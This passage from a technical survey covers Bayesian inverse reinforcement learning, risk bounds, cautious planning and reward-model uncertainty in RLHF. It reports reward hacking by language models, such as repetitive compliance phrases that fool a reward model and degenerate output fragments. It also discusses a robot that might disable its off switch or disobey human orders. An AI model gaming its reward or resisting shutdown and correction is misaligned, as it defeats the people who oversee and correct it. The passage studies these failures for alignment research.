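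Bajgar and colleagues tested both aims with QVIRL. On random grids, the learner chose up to 30 starting states and saw five steps from each. When it chose by information gain, QVIRL almost matched ValueWalk, the slower reference method, while AVRIL stopped improving after 10 requests. This fits the fact that AVRIL's posterior doesn't narrow when the learner sees the same step again. On Lunar Lander, QVIRL started with one trajectory, chose from 100 starting states and received ten steps per request. Both information gain and ActiveVaR did substantially better than random requests. Random requests were the only comparison on this task, so a measure of uncertainty that takes less compute, such as disagreement between several separately trained models, might have done as well.

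### Bounding the loss of a policy

After one ring-road trip in the town, an apprentice that takes the ring road has an expected loss of only 0.16. Someone deciding whether to trust it may also want to know that it loses 0.81 if the true reward is "parking only", which has a posterior probability of 0.20.

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure this with the value at risk, the loss that a policy stays within with a chosen probability $\alpha$. In the town, the 95% value at risk is 0.81. For each reward $R_i$ sampled from the posterior, they compute the loss

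$$Z_i = V^*_{R_i} - V^{\pi}_{R_i}$$

and sort the results. With $N$ samples, the loss at position $N\alpha$ estimates the value at risk. To allow for sampling error, they move further up the list, to position

$$k = \Big\lceil N\alpha + z_{1-\delta}\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)} - \tfrac12 \Big\rceil$$

where $z_{1-\delta}$ is a quantile of the standard normal distribution. With 1,000 samples, for example, the 950th loss estimates the 95% value at risk, and the 961st is an upper bound on it with 95% confidence. The formula treats the samples as independent, so the correlated samples from MCMC make the true confidence lower. Brown and Niekum also require the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1, since otherwise doubling the reward would double the loss.

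A bound that needs no prior comes from the max-margin literature. With the same limit on the weights, the demonstrator can outscore a policy by at most the largest difference between their expected totals for any single feature. This tighter version of Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds for every linear reward. It limits the policy's loss only if the demonstrator was optimal, and the learner also needs an accurate estimate of the demonstrator's feature totals.

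That estimate can take many demonstrations. Brown and Niekum compared bounds on 200 random 9 by 9 grids, using policies from Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm. The Bayesian bound on the 95% value at risk was on average 0.94 above the true loss after one optimal demonstration and 0.13 above it after nine. It was at least as high as the true loss in 98% of cases. A guarantee based on Syed and Schapire's sample-size theorem gave 143 after one demonstration and 48 after nine. No policy in these grids can lose more than 10, because the rewards of any two cells differ by at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so the guarantee is useless with so few demonstrations. It would take 23,146 demonstrations for the guarantee to match the Bayesian bound after one.

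The conditions favored the Bayesian bound because the true weights came from the learner's prior. When the demonstrator chose at random 20% of the time, a learner that assumed $\beta = 50$ often produced bounds below the true loss. Values of $\beta$ between about 1 and 10 gave reliable bounds that were still tighter than the feature-count bound.

Brown and Niekum's driving test shows why the likelihood helps. The learner saw 100 steps of a driver who changed lanes at random but never hit anything, then bounded the losses of three other policies.

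| Policy | Collisions | Feature-count bound | Value-at-risk bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Ignores cars, stays on the road | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature-count bound ranks the safe policy last because its preference for the right lane makes its feature counts differ so much from the demonstration's. If the reward depended only on lanes, the safe policy could be the worst. But the demonstrator's random lane changes would then be mistakes and the lack of collisions a coincidence, so the likelihood makes such a reward improbable.

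### Bayesian REX on Atari games

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman et al., 2020) applied value at risk to Atari games. Its method, Bayesian REX, avoids repeated planning by learning from ranked pairs of demonstrations. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of each ranking from the total rewards of the two trajectories, so the learner never needs $Q^*$. The reward is a weighted sum of 64 features from a neural network, and only the weights change during sampling. Sampling 100,000 rewards took about five minutes on a laptop, while ordinary Bayesian IRL would have needed more than 10 hours of training for a single sample.

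Because the reward is linear in the features, one estimate of a policy's feature totals gives its return under every sampled reward. The table compares these returns with the true game scores, which the reward learner didn't see. The partly trained policies learned from the true score and serve only as test cases.

| Game | Policy | Mean return | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
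| Beam Rider | Best partly trained policy | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider | Do nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout | Best partly trained policy | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout | Trained on the MAP reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| Breakout | Do nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, doing nothing has the highest mean return because the game then lasts almost 100,000 steps, and even a small positive reward per step adds up to a large total. The 5th percentile shows that this total is very uncertain.

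In Breakout, the 5th percentile is misleading because it is far lower for the MAP policy, which scores 401, than for a policy that does nothing and scores zero. The best demonstration scored only 32, so the learner had no evidence about whether hitting the higher bricks was good. A low percentile therefore means that the demonstrations leave a policy's value uncertain, and the policy may still be excellent. After Brown and colleagues added one ranked trajectory from each of these two policies, the MAP policy's 5th percentile rose to 289 and the mean return of doing nothing fell to −5.

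### Planning for the bad cases

The posterior can also change which policy the apprentice chooses. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, introduced BROIL, which maximizes

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi_R\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[V^\pi_R\big]$$

over policies. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the policy's average value over the worst $1-\alpha$ share of the posterior. With $\lambda = 1$, the apprentice plans with the mean reward as usual, and lower values make it more cautious.

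Suppose no demonstration covers a new lane to the car park. Under the posterior, the lane is worth 1 more than the usual route with probability 0.9 and 5 less with probability 0.1. Its average advantage is 0.4, so an apprentice with $\lambda = 1$ takes it. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the CVaR of this advantage is −5, so an apprentice with $\lambda$ below about 0.93 avoids the lane.

Sometimes the best hedge is to choose at random. If one of two car parks is worth 1 and the other −1, but the apprentice doesn't know which, always using the same one risks an average of −1. Tossing a coin each day gives an average of 0 under either reward, though individual days can still be bad. BROIL found a similar policy for a factory with ageing machines and uncertain repair costs. The risk-neutral policy never replaced parts, while the most cautious one replaced them some of the time in the middle stages of wear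 and always in the last stage.

A policy's value under each sampled reward is linear in how often it takes each action in each state, so BROIL is a linear program. A laptop solved it for a 3,600-state grid in about two minutes, not counting the time to sample the posterior.

Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, replaced the linear program with reinforcement learning, which extends the method to continuous states and unknown transitions. They used three ranked pairs of demonstrations to teach a simulated robot to collect trash. A policy trained on the posterior mean collected 1.6 pieces per test episode, and one trained on the BROIL objective collected 8.4.

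This is compatible with Theorem 3, which is only about averages over the posterior. However, caution may not explain the whole gap. The mean reward gave about equal weight to picking up trash and to being in the white area where the trash lay. If the robot could earn both rewards at once, the best policy for the mean reward would still collect as much trash as possible, so the training algorithm may have failed to find that policy. Javed and colleagues also report the best value of $\lambda$, which a user couldn't identify without knowing the true reward.

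Their robot-arm test is a clearer example of hedging. None of the demonstrations entered one region of the table, so that region's reward weight could be anywhere from −1 to 1, with a slightly positive mean. In new layouts, the arm trained on the mean reward spent 13.5 of 200 steps in the region, compared with 1.7 for the cautious arm. The two arms spent similar time at the target (94.5 and 102.0 steps, respectively). Avoiding the region is an improvement only if the region is harmful, which the demonstrations didn't show.

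Hedging can also make little difference. In the grid tests by Bajgar and colleagues, planning for the worst 10% of rewards barely helped QVIRL. It helped ValueWalk only slightly more, raising the return in those cases from 59.9 to 62.1 but lowering the average return from 112.1 to 107.7.

### Worst-case protection without a prior

Syed and Schapire's 2007 method, MWAL, protects the apprentice without a posterior. It treats apprenticeship as a game in which an opponent chooses the reward weights that are worst for the apprentice:

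$$\max_\pi \min_w\; w \cdot \big(\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\big)$$

The weights must be nonnegative and sum to 1. The apprentice can guarantee a lead of at least 0 by copying the demonstrator, and it can do better if some policy beats the demonstrator on every feature. Suppose a clumsy driver averages 4 for both speed and comfort, and the apprentice finds a policy that averages 5 for speed and 6 for comfort. The apprentice leads by at least 1 for any choice of weights.

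This advantage depends on knowing that speed and comfort are both good. If comfort might be bad, the opponent can give it a weight of −1, which puts the apprentice 2 behind. Brown and colleagues show that when the signs are unknown, the apprentice's worst-case lead is minus the largest difference between its total and the demonstrator's on any feature. The safest policy is then to match the demonstrator exactly.

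They compared BROIL with a linear-programming version of the minimax method on a small grid, after a single demonstration. BROIL had a higher expected return and CVaR. But they had removed the assumption about signs, so the minimax method could only try to match the demonstrator's feature totals. It did so with a very random policy that didn't always reach the exit quickly. They also evaluated both methods under the posterior BROIL had used for planning, which favours BROIL.

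With accurate feature totals, a minimax method guarantees that the apprentice does about as well as the demonstrator under every reward in the allowed set, even rewards that make the demonstrations absurd. This guarantee doesn't depend on $\beta$, but it is weak if the demonstrator is bad. The Bayesian bound compares the policy with the best possible one, so it can still be useful when the demonstrator makes mistakes. However, it covers only rewards that are probable under the posterior, and a wrong prior or $\beta$ can make the bound too low. Both approaches can fail if the true reward depends on something the features leave out.

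### Deferring to a person

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, a person can approve the action or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is the best outcome for the person, but it is uncertain how much the action is worth to them.

Suppose a robot car assigns probability 0.8 to a route being worth 2 to its passenger and probability 0.2 to it being worth −3, while switching off is worth 0. Acting immediately is worth 1 on average. Waiting for a passenger who always decides correctly is worth $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$, because the passenger stops the car when the route is worth −3. A car with a single reward estimate, such as one from MMP, would calculate no gain from waiting, because at best the passenger would make the same choice as the car.

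For a robot whose belief about the action's value $U$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the advantage of waiting is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[p'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{correction})$$

Here $p(U)$ is the probability that the person approves an action worth $U$, and $p'$ is its slope. In a correction, the person overrules what the robot would have done by itself. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's approval depends strongly on the action's value. The second term is the loss that corrections would cause if they were unrelated to that value.

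The advantage of waiting shrinks quickly as the robot learns. With $\mu = 1$ and a person who never makes mistakes, it is 0.40 at $\sigma = 2$, 0.08 at $\sigma = 1$ and 0.004 at $\sigma = 0.5$. If the person makes mistakes, the advantage can become negative. When the passenger in the original example gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, waiting is worth 1.38, still more than acting immediately. But if further demonstrations reduce the probability of the bad case to 0.01, waiting is worth 1.78 and acting immediately 1.95, so the car stops asking.

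Designers could deliberately keep the robot uncertain, but this makes it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior, and preserving its incentive to wait reduced that value more when it had more actions to choose from. The model also assumes that the robot can learn only from the person's decision. With another source of information, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. A minimax robot would keep deferring to a reliable person as long as a bad outcome remained possible, however improbable. But its worst-case value is 0 whether it waits or switches itself off, so it would have no preference between the two.

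In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives repeated orders and can disobey them. If its model of the person is correct, acting on the posterior mean is at least as good on average as always obeying. In the long run, the robot follows only optimal orders. They consider this desirable in principle, since a self-driving car shouldn't let a child accidentally switch it to manual driving.

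The model may be wrong. Suppose a passenger orders a route because it passes a pharmacy, but the car's only features are speed and comfort. One alternative is faster and more comfortable, and another is slower and less comfortable by the same amounts. No weighting of speed and comfort makes the passenger's route strictly the best, so the car treats a sensible order as a mistake. Milli and colleagues found that missing features make a robot less obedient than it should be, and it can then do worse than a robot that always obeys. Irrelevant extra features make it more obedient.

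In Milli and colleagues' model, the maximum-likelihood reward can be safer to use than the posterior mean. A robot that uses the maximum-likelihood reward takes the same actions even if it assumes the wrong $\beta$. With the posterior mean, the same error can change what the robot does, because the prior fixes the reward's scale. The maximum-likelihood robot also obeys a person's first order whenever any robot that plans with a reward estimate would. If it is about to disobey that order, its features are probably incomplete, and Milli and colleagues use this as a signal that it should be more obedient.

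## Does the distinction carry over to language models?

The two ways of scoring a reward carry over to language models almost unchanged, because developers learn rewards from people's choices between pairs of responses. Most reward models use the same kind of likelihood as Bayesian IRL but return a single reward instead of a posterior over rewards.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a language model to follow instructions. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second language model, the reward model, to give the preferred response a higher score. They then use reinforcement learning to train the first model to produce responses that score well. They can repeat the last two steps with new comparisons.

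### A likelihood or a margin

Write $r_w$ for the score of the preferred response and $r_l$ for the score of the other. The Bradley–Terry loss is minus the log of the probability that the choice model gives to the person's choice:

$$L_{\text{BT}} = \ln\big(1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}\big)$$

A hinge loss on the same pair requires only a lead of $M$:

$$L_{\text{hinge}} = \max\big(0,\; M-(r_w-r_l)\big)$$

With $M = 1$, the hinge loss is zero once the preferred response's reward leads by 1. The Bradley–Terry loss is still 0.31 at that point and falls to 0.05 at a lead of 3. As with the two car parks, fitting with the Bradley–Terry loss recovers how divided people are, while fitting with the hinge loss alone recovers only which response most of them prefer. But datasets often have only one judgement per pair. The reward model must then estimate how divided people are from similar pairs, and if nothing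 in the data contradicts a preference, training with the Bradley–Terry loss keeps widening the gap between the two rewards.

Standard RLHF reward models use the Bradley–Terry loss. So does direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by how much its log-probability has risen since training began. SLiC-HF, another method from 2023, applies a hinge loss to the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities.

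An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model is a point estimate fitted by maximum likelihood. Its output probabilities describe how consistently people choose between responses, not how certain its reward estimates are. A probability of 0.5 could mean that people are evenly split or that the training data contained nothing similar.

### Adding uncertainty to reward models

This matters because developers search for responses with high scores. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model generates $n$ responses and the one that the reward model scores highest is kept. If 100 responses are equally good and their scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score is about 2.5 too high on average. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) shows an extreme case from long RLHF training. A response that repeated phrases about compliance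 and quality scored 7.1 with the reward model, but −0.9 with a larger model that stood in for human judgement.

One remedy is to train several reward models separately, which together are called an ensemble. Where they disagree, the score is uncertain. Yang and colleagues cite earlier findings that using the average or the lowest score reduces this kind of exploitation, though the models can all make the same mistake.

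Yang and colleagues' own method uses the Laplace approximation. They train one reward model as usual, then fit a Gaussian around its parameters, with a width that depends on how sharply the posterior falls away from its peak. This gives each response a mean score and a variance, and they subtract a multiple of the variance or the standard deviation from the mean. They tested this with a 70-million-parameter reward model and up to 12,500 responses per prompt from a 1.4-billion-parameter model. Without the penalty, quality eventually fell as $n$ grew. The penalty reduced this decline considerably, although they report the results only as curves.

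By Theorem 3, a penalty shouldn't be necessary if the posterior is correct and only average quality matters. The mean of a correct posterior already accounts for the search, because it pulls poorly supported scores towards the prior. The Laplace approximation keeps each mean at the value found by ordinary training, so the penalty has to make this correction instead, and an engineer has to choose its size.

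*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) has the most direct link to Bayesian IRL. Its method, Approximated Variational Alignment (AVA), applies AVRIL to text, treating the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The table shows how often AVA and Bradley–Terry each ranked the preferred response higher, using two small base models. The last column compares 7-billion-parameter models trained with the GPT-2 rewards.

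| Dataset | Bradley–Terry, GPT-2 | AVA, GPT-2 | Bradley–Terry, BART | AVA, BART | AVA wins / ties / losses after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 70.0% | 70.3% | 69.0% | 72.3% | 9.2% / 81.7% / 9.1% |
| Helpfulness | 69.4% | 72.4% | 67.6% | 74.8% | 1.8% / 97.2% / 1.0% |
| Summaries | 59.3% | 61.8% | 59.3% | 64.3% | 18.5% / 66.3% / 15.2% |

AVA ranked responses more accurately, but this made little difference after reinforcement learning, which used only the mean reward. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the uncertainty was useful.

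It's also unclear how much of the accuracy comes from Bayesian inference. The derivation requires the probability that a demonstrator would *not* write the rejected response. This probability is almost 1 for any particular long response, whatever the reward, so it provides almost no information. Cai and colleagues replace its logarithm with minus the log-probability of the rejected response, which can be large but isn't a log-likelihood. Removing the IRL terms lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 9.5 points. But removing either of two unrelated components gave accuracies identical to two decimals in five of six tests, so the published ablations may contain an error.

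In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) train a reward model to adapt to examples of preferences in its prompt. For each pair of responses, the model returns a Beta distribution over the probability that a person would prefer the first. With base models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, adding more examples raised accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark from 60.5% to 70.8%. This gain measures the value of the examples, not of the Beta distribution.

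The width of that distribution depends partly on a training setting, $\lambda$. Hong and colleagues prove that, with a uniform prior and $N$ examples in the prompt, the loss for a single pair is lowest at the posterior that would follow from $N/\lambda$ people all preferring the same response. With 16 examples, the mean of this posterior is 0.94 if $\lambda = 1$ and 0.99 if $\lambda = 0.1$, whatever the examples contain. A network that has to fit many pairs at once can't reach this optimum for each of them, but the loss still pushes it in that direction.

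Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, study process reward models, which estimate the chance that a partly finished solution will lead to a correct answer. They treat the predictions of an ensemble's members as the possible values of a posterior. A network first gives more weight to the members it predicts will be reliable on the given problem. A second step shifts weight towards lower estimates. Suppose three members predict 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 after the first step. The weighted average is 0.62. If the second step multiplies each weight by $e^{-r/0.2}$, where $r$ is the member's prediction, and the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the average falls to 0.52.

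The second step is included because a strong model often produces the training labels, while a weaker model must finish the solution. Qiao and colleagues report more accurate rewards and better performance on multimodal reasoning benchmarks. But the step can correct an overestimate only if the members disagree. If all three predict 0.8 because they learned from the same strong model, the average stays at 0.8.

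A posterior can also help choose which comparisons to collect. In *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, Feng and Fu (2025) sample a value function from the posterior, act on it, and ask for a comparison with the behaviour of an older policy. They prove that the total loss over $T$ rounds grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$, so the average loss per round shrinks. They assume that the learner's set of candidate functions includes the true one.

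### Recovering the reward behind a trained model

IRL can also help an auditor find out what RLHF trained a model to pursue. The auditor gives the same prompts to the tuned model and the model it was tuned from, then looks for a reward that explains the difference in their responses.

RLHF usually maximizes reward minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. If training reaches the optimum, then

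$$\pi_E(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/c}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi_E$ is the tuned model and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is a softmax demonstrator, and $1/c$ plays the role of the rationality coefficient.

Suppose half of the starting model's replies to a prompt are polite and half are rude, and RLHF raises the polite share to 80%. The reward for a polite reply is then $c \ln 4$ higher than for a rude one. If an auditor draws one reply from each model and gets one polite and one rude, the polite one came from the tuned model 80% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model that treats the tuned model's reply as the preferred one gives an estimate of $\ln 4$ for the difference, which is correct up to the scale $c$. A hinge loss with a small penalty on the weights gives the margin $M$ instead.

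Four studies have tried this kind of extraction. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) used a max-margin method. Patel and colleagues gave extra weight to pairs that the learned reward ranked wrongly or scored almost equally. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) fitted a posterior with the Bradley–Terry likelihood. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained a single reward to distinguish the tuned model's response from several by the starting model.

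| Method | Output | Model parameters | Target of RLHF | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-margin | One reward | 70 and 410 million | Low toxicity | Classified 84% and 89% of texts correctly |
| Failure-aware | One reward | 135 to 410 million | Low toxicity | F1 score of up to 0.80 |
| Bayesian | Distribution | 70 million to 8 billion | Low toxicity or helpfulness | Ranked 77% of toxicity pairs and 73% of helpfulness pairs correctly (8 billion) |
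| Contrastive | One reward | 7 to 8 billion | Five known reward models | Ranked 84–88% of pairs correctly |

The results aren't directly comparable because the tests differ. Two of the studies cover only toxicity, which may be unusually easy to recover. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the Bayesian method's reward had an AUC of 0.92 for separating toxic from non-toxic texts, but 0.70 for helpfulness.

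A reward can also classify toxicity well without matching the reward used in training. Joselowitz and colleagues report that their extracted rewards classified texts slightly better than the true reward did, so the extracted rewards can't be exact copies. When the researchers trained new models with the extracted rewards, the smaller model produced toxic text 6.2% of the time, compared with 6.7% under the true reward and 12.4% before RLHF. For the larger model, the figures were 22.3%, 22.2% and 23.7%. The true reward had barely changed the larger model, so the close match there is weak evidence that the true reward was recovered.

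Their printed loss isn't a true hinge either, because it keeps falling as the tuned response's lead grows. It is $-x$ when the tuned response leads by $x$ and twice the shortfall when it trails. The gap that minimizes the average loss is therefore zero if one kind of response wins 60% of comparisons, but infinite if it wins 70%. The training settings include a minimum margin, so the code may have used a different loss.

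Failure-aware extraction shows that a learned reward can classify better while matching the true reward less closely. Its best classifier raised the F1 score from 0.760 to 0.802, but its distance from the true reward also rose, from 0.709 to 0.822. The text nevertheless describes this version as the most faithful. The rewards were still useful for retraining. About 6% of a small model's outputs were toxic after retraining with a failure-aware reward, compared with 9% for ordinary extraction and 4% for the true reward.

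Patel and colleagues also prove that requiring a larger margin on difficult pairs shrinks the set of rewards that fit. In the max-margin case, this removes very little real ambiguity. If the margin rises from 1 to 2, doubling any excluded reward puts it back in the set without changing how it ranks responses.

Beigi and colleagues provide the best evidence that extraction can work beyond toxicity. Across the five reward models, the rank correlation between the extracted and true rewards was 0.81 to 0.89. They also trained new models on the extracted rewards, and GPT-4 preferred the new models' responses to those of the original tuned models in 46–49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. They also broke the reward into features to find the ones that RLHF had exploited, such as padding and needless caveats. This requires about 100 to 500 examples of known exploits.

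They acknowledge that many rewards can produce the same behaviour, but argue that an auditor needs only one that explains it. That seems reasonable for reproducing the behaviour, but it is riskier for diagnosis, since another reward that fits equally well might explain the behaviour with different features.

### Did a posterior reveal hidden ambiguity?

An auditor can see some ambiguity in the reward without a posterior. Joselowitz and colleagues saved the reward after each of 60 rounds of training. Eight of these rewards had F1 scores above 0.80, but some gave toxic text large negative rewards while others gave non-toxic text large positive ones. Part of this variation may be a harmless constant shift. The rounds of one training run aren't samples from a posterior, so they don't show how probable each reward is.

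The strongest evidence for using a posterior comes from a test by Bou and colleagues, who added irrelevant keywords to some prompts and tried to detect the affected responses. A toxicity classifier did little better than chance, with an AUC of at most 0.58, while the posterior mean reward reached 0.63–0.71 and the posterior variance 0.86–0.88. The variance therefore contained information that the single best estimate lacked.

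However, this may be information about the text more than about the reward. The reward is a weighted sum of standardized features $\phi_i$, and the approximate posterior treats the weights as independent, so the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}[R(o)] = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\, \phi_i(o)^2$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of weight $i$. If these standard deviations are similar, the variance mostly measures how far a text is from the average training text. Bou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.989 between the variance and a standard measure of that distance. The distance alone might have detected the keywords just as well, but they didn't include it in the comparison.

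They also fitted the posterior in five rounds, using each round's posterior as the next round's prior. Compared with a single round, this barely changed pairwise accuracy (75.2% against 76.0%) but narrowed the posterior. The log-determinant of its covariance, a measure of its total volume, fell from −196 to −897. If the reward has one weight for each of the 1-billion-parameter model's 2,048 hidden dimensions, the typical standard deviation of a weight fell only from 0.95 to 0.80.

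Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in one batch or five. If both fits used all the pairs, the difference must come from the approximation or from the extra optimization steps. If the single round used fewer pairs, the narrower posterior reflects more data.

Training on the mean reward after the first round led to reward hacking, with the model avoiding toxic language by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". From the second round onwards, its responses were coherent, and toxicity fell about as much as it did under the true reward. Since training used only the posterior mean, a single reward fitted to the same pairs might have improved just as much. The wider posterior after the first round could have served as a warning, but an auditor would have needed to know in advance how narrow it had to be.
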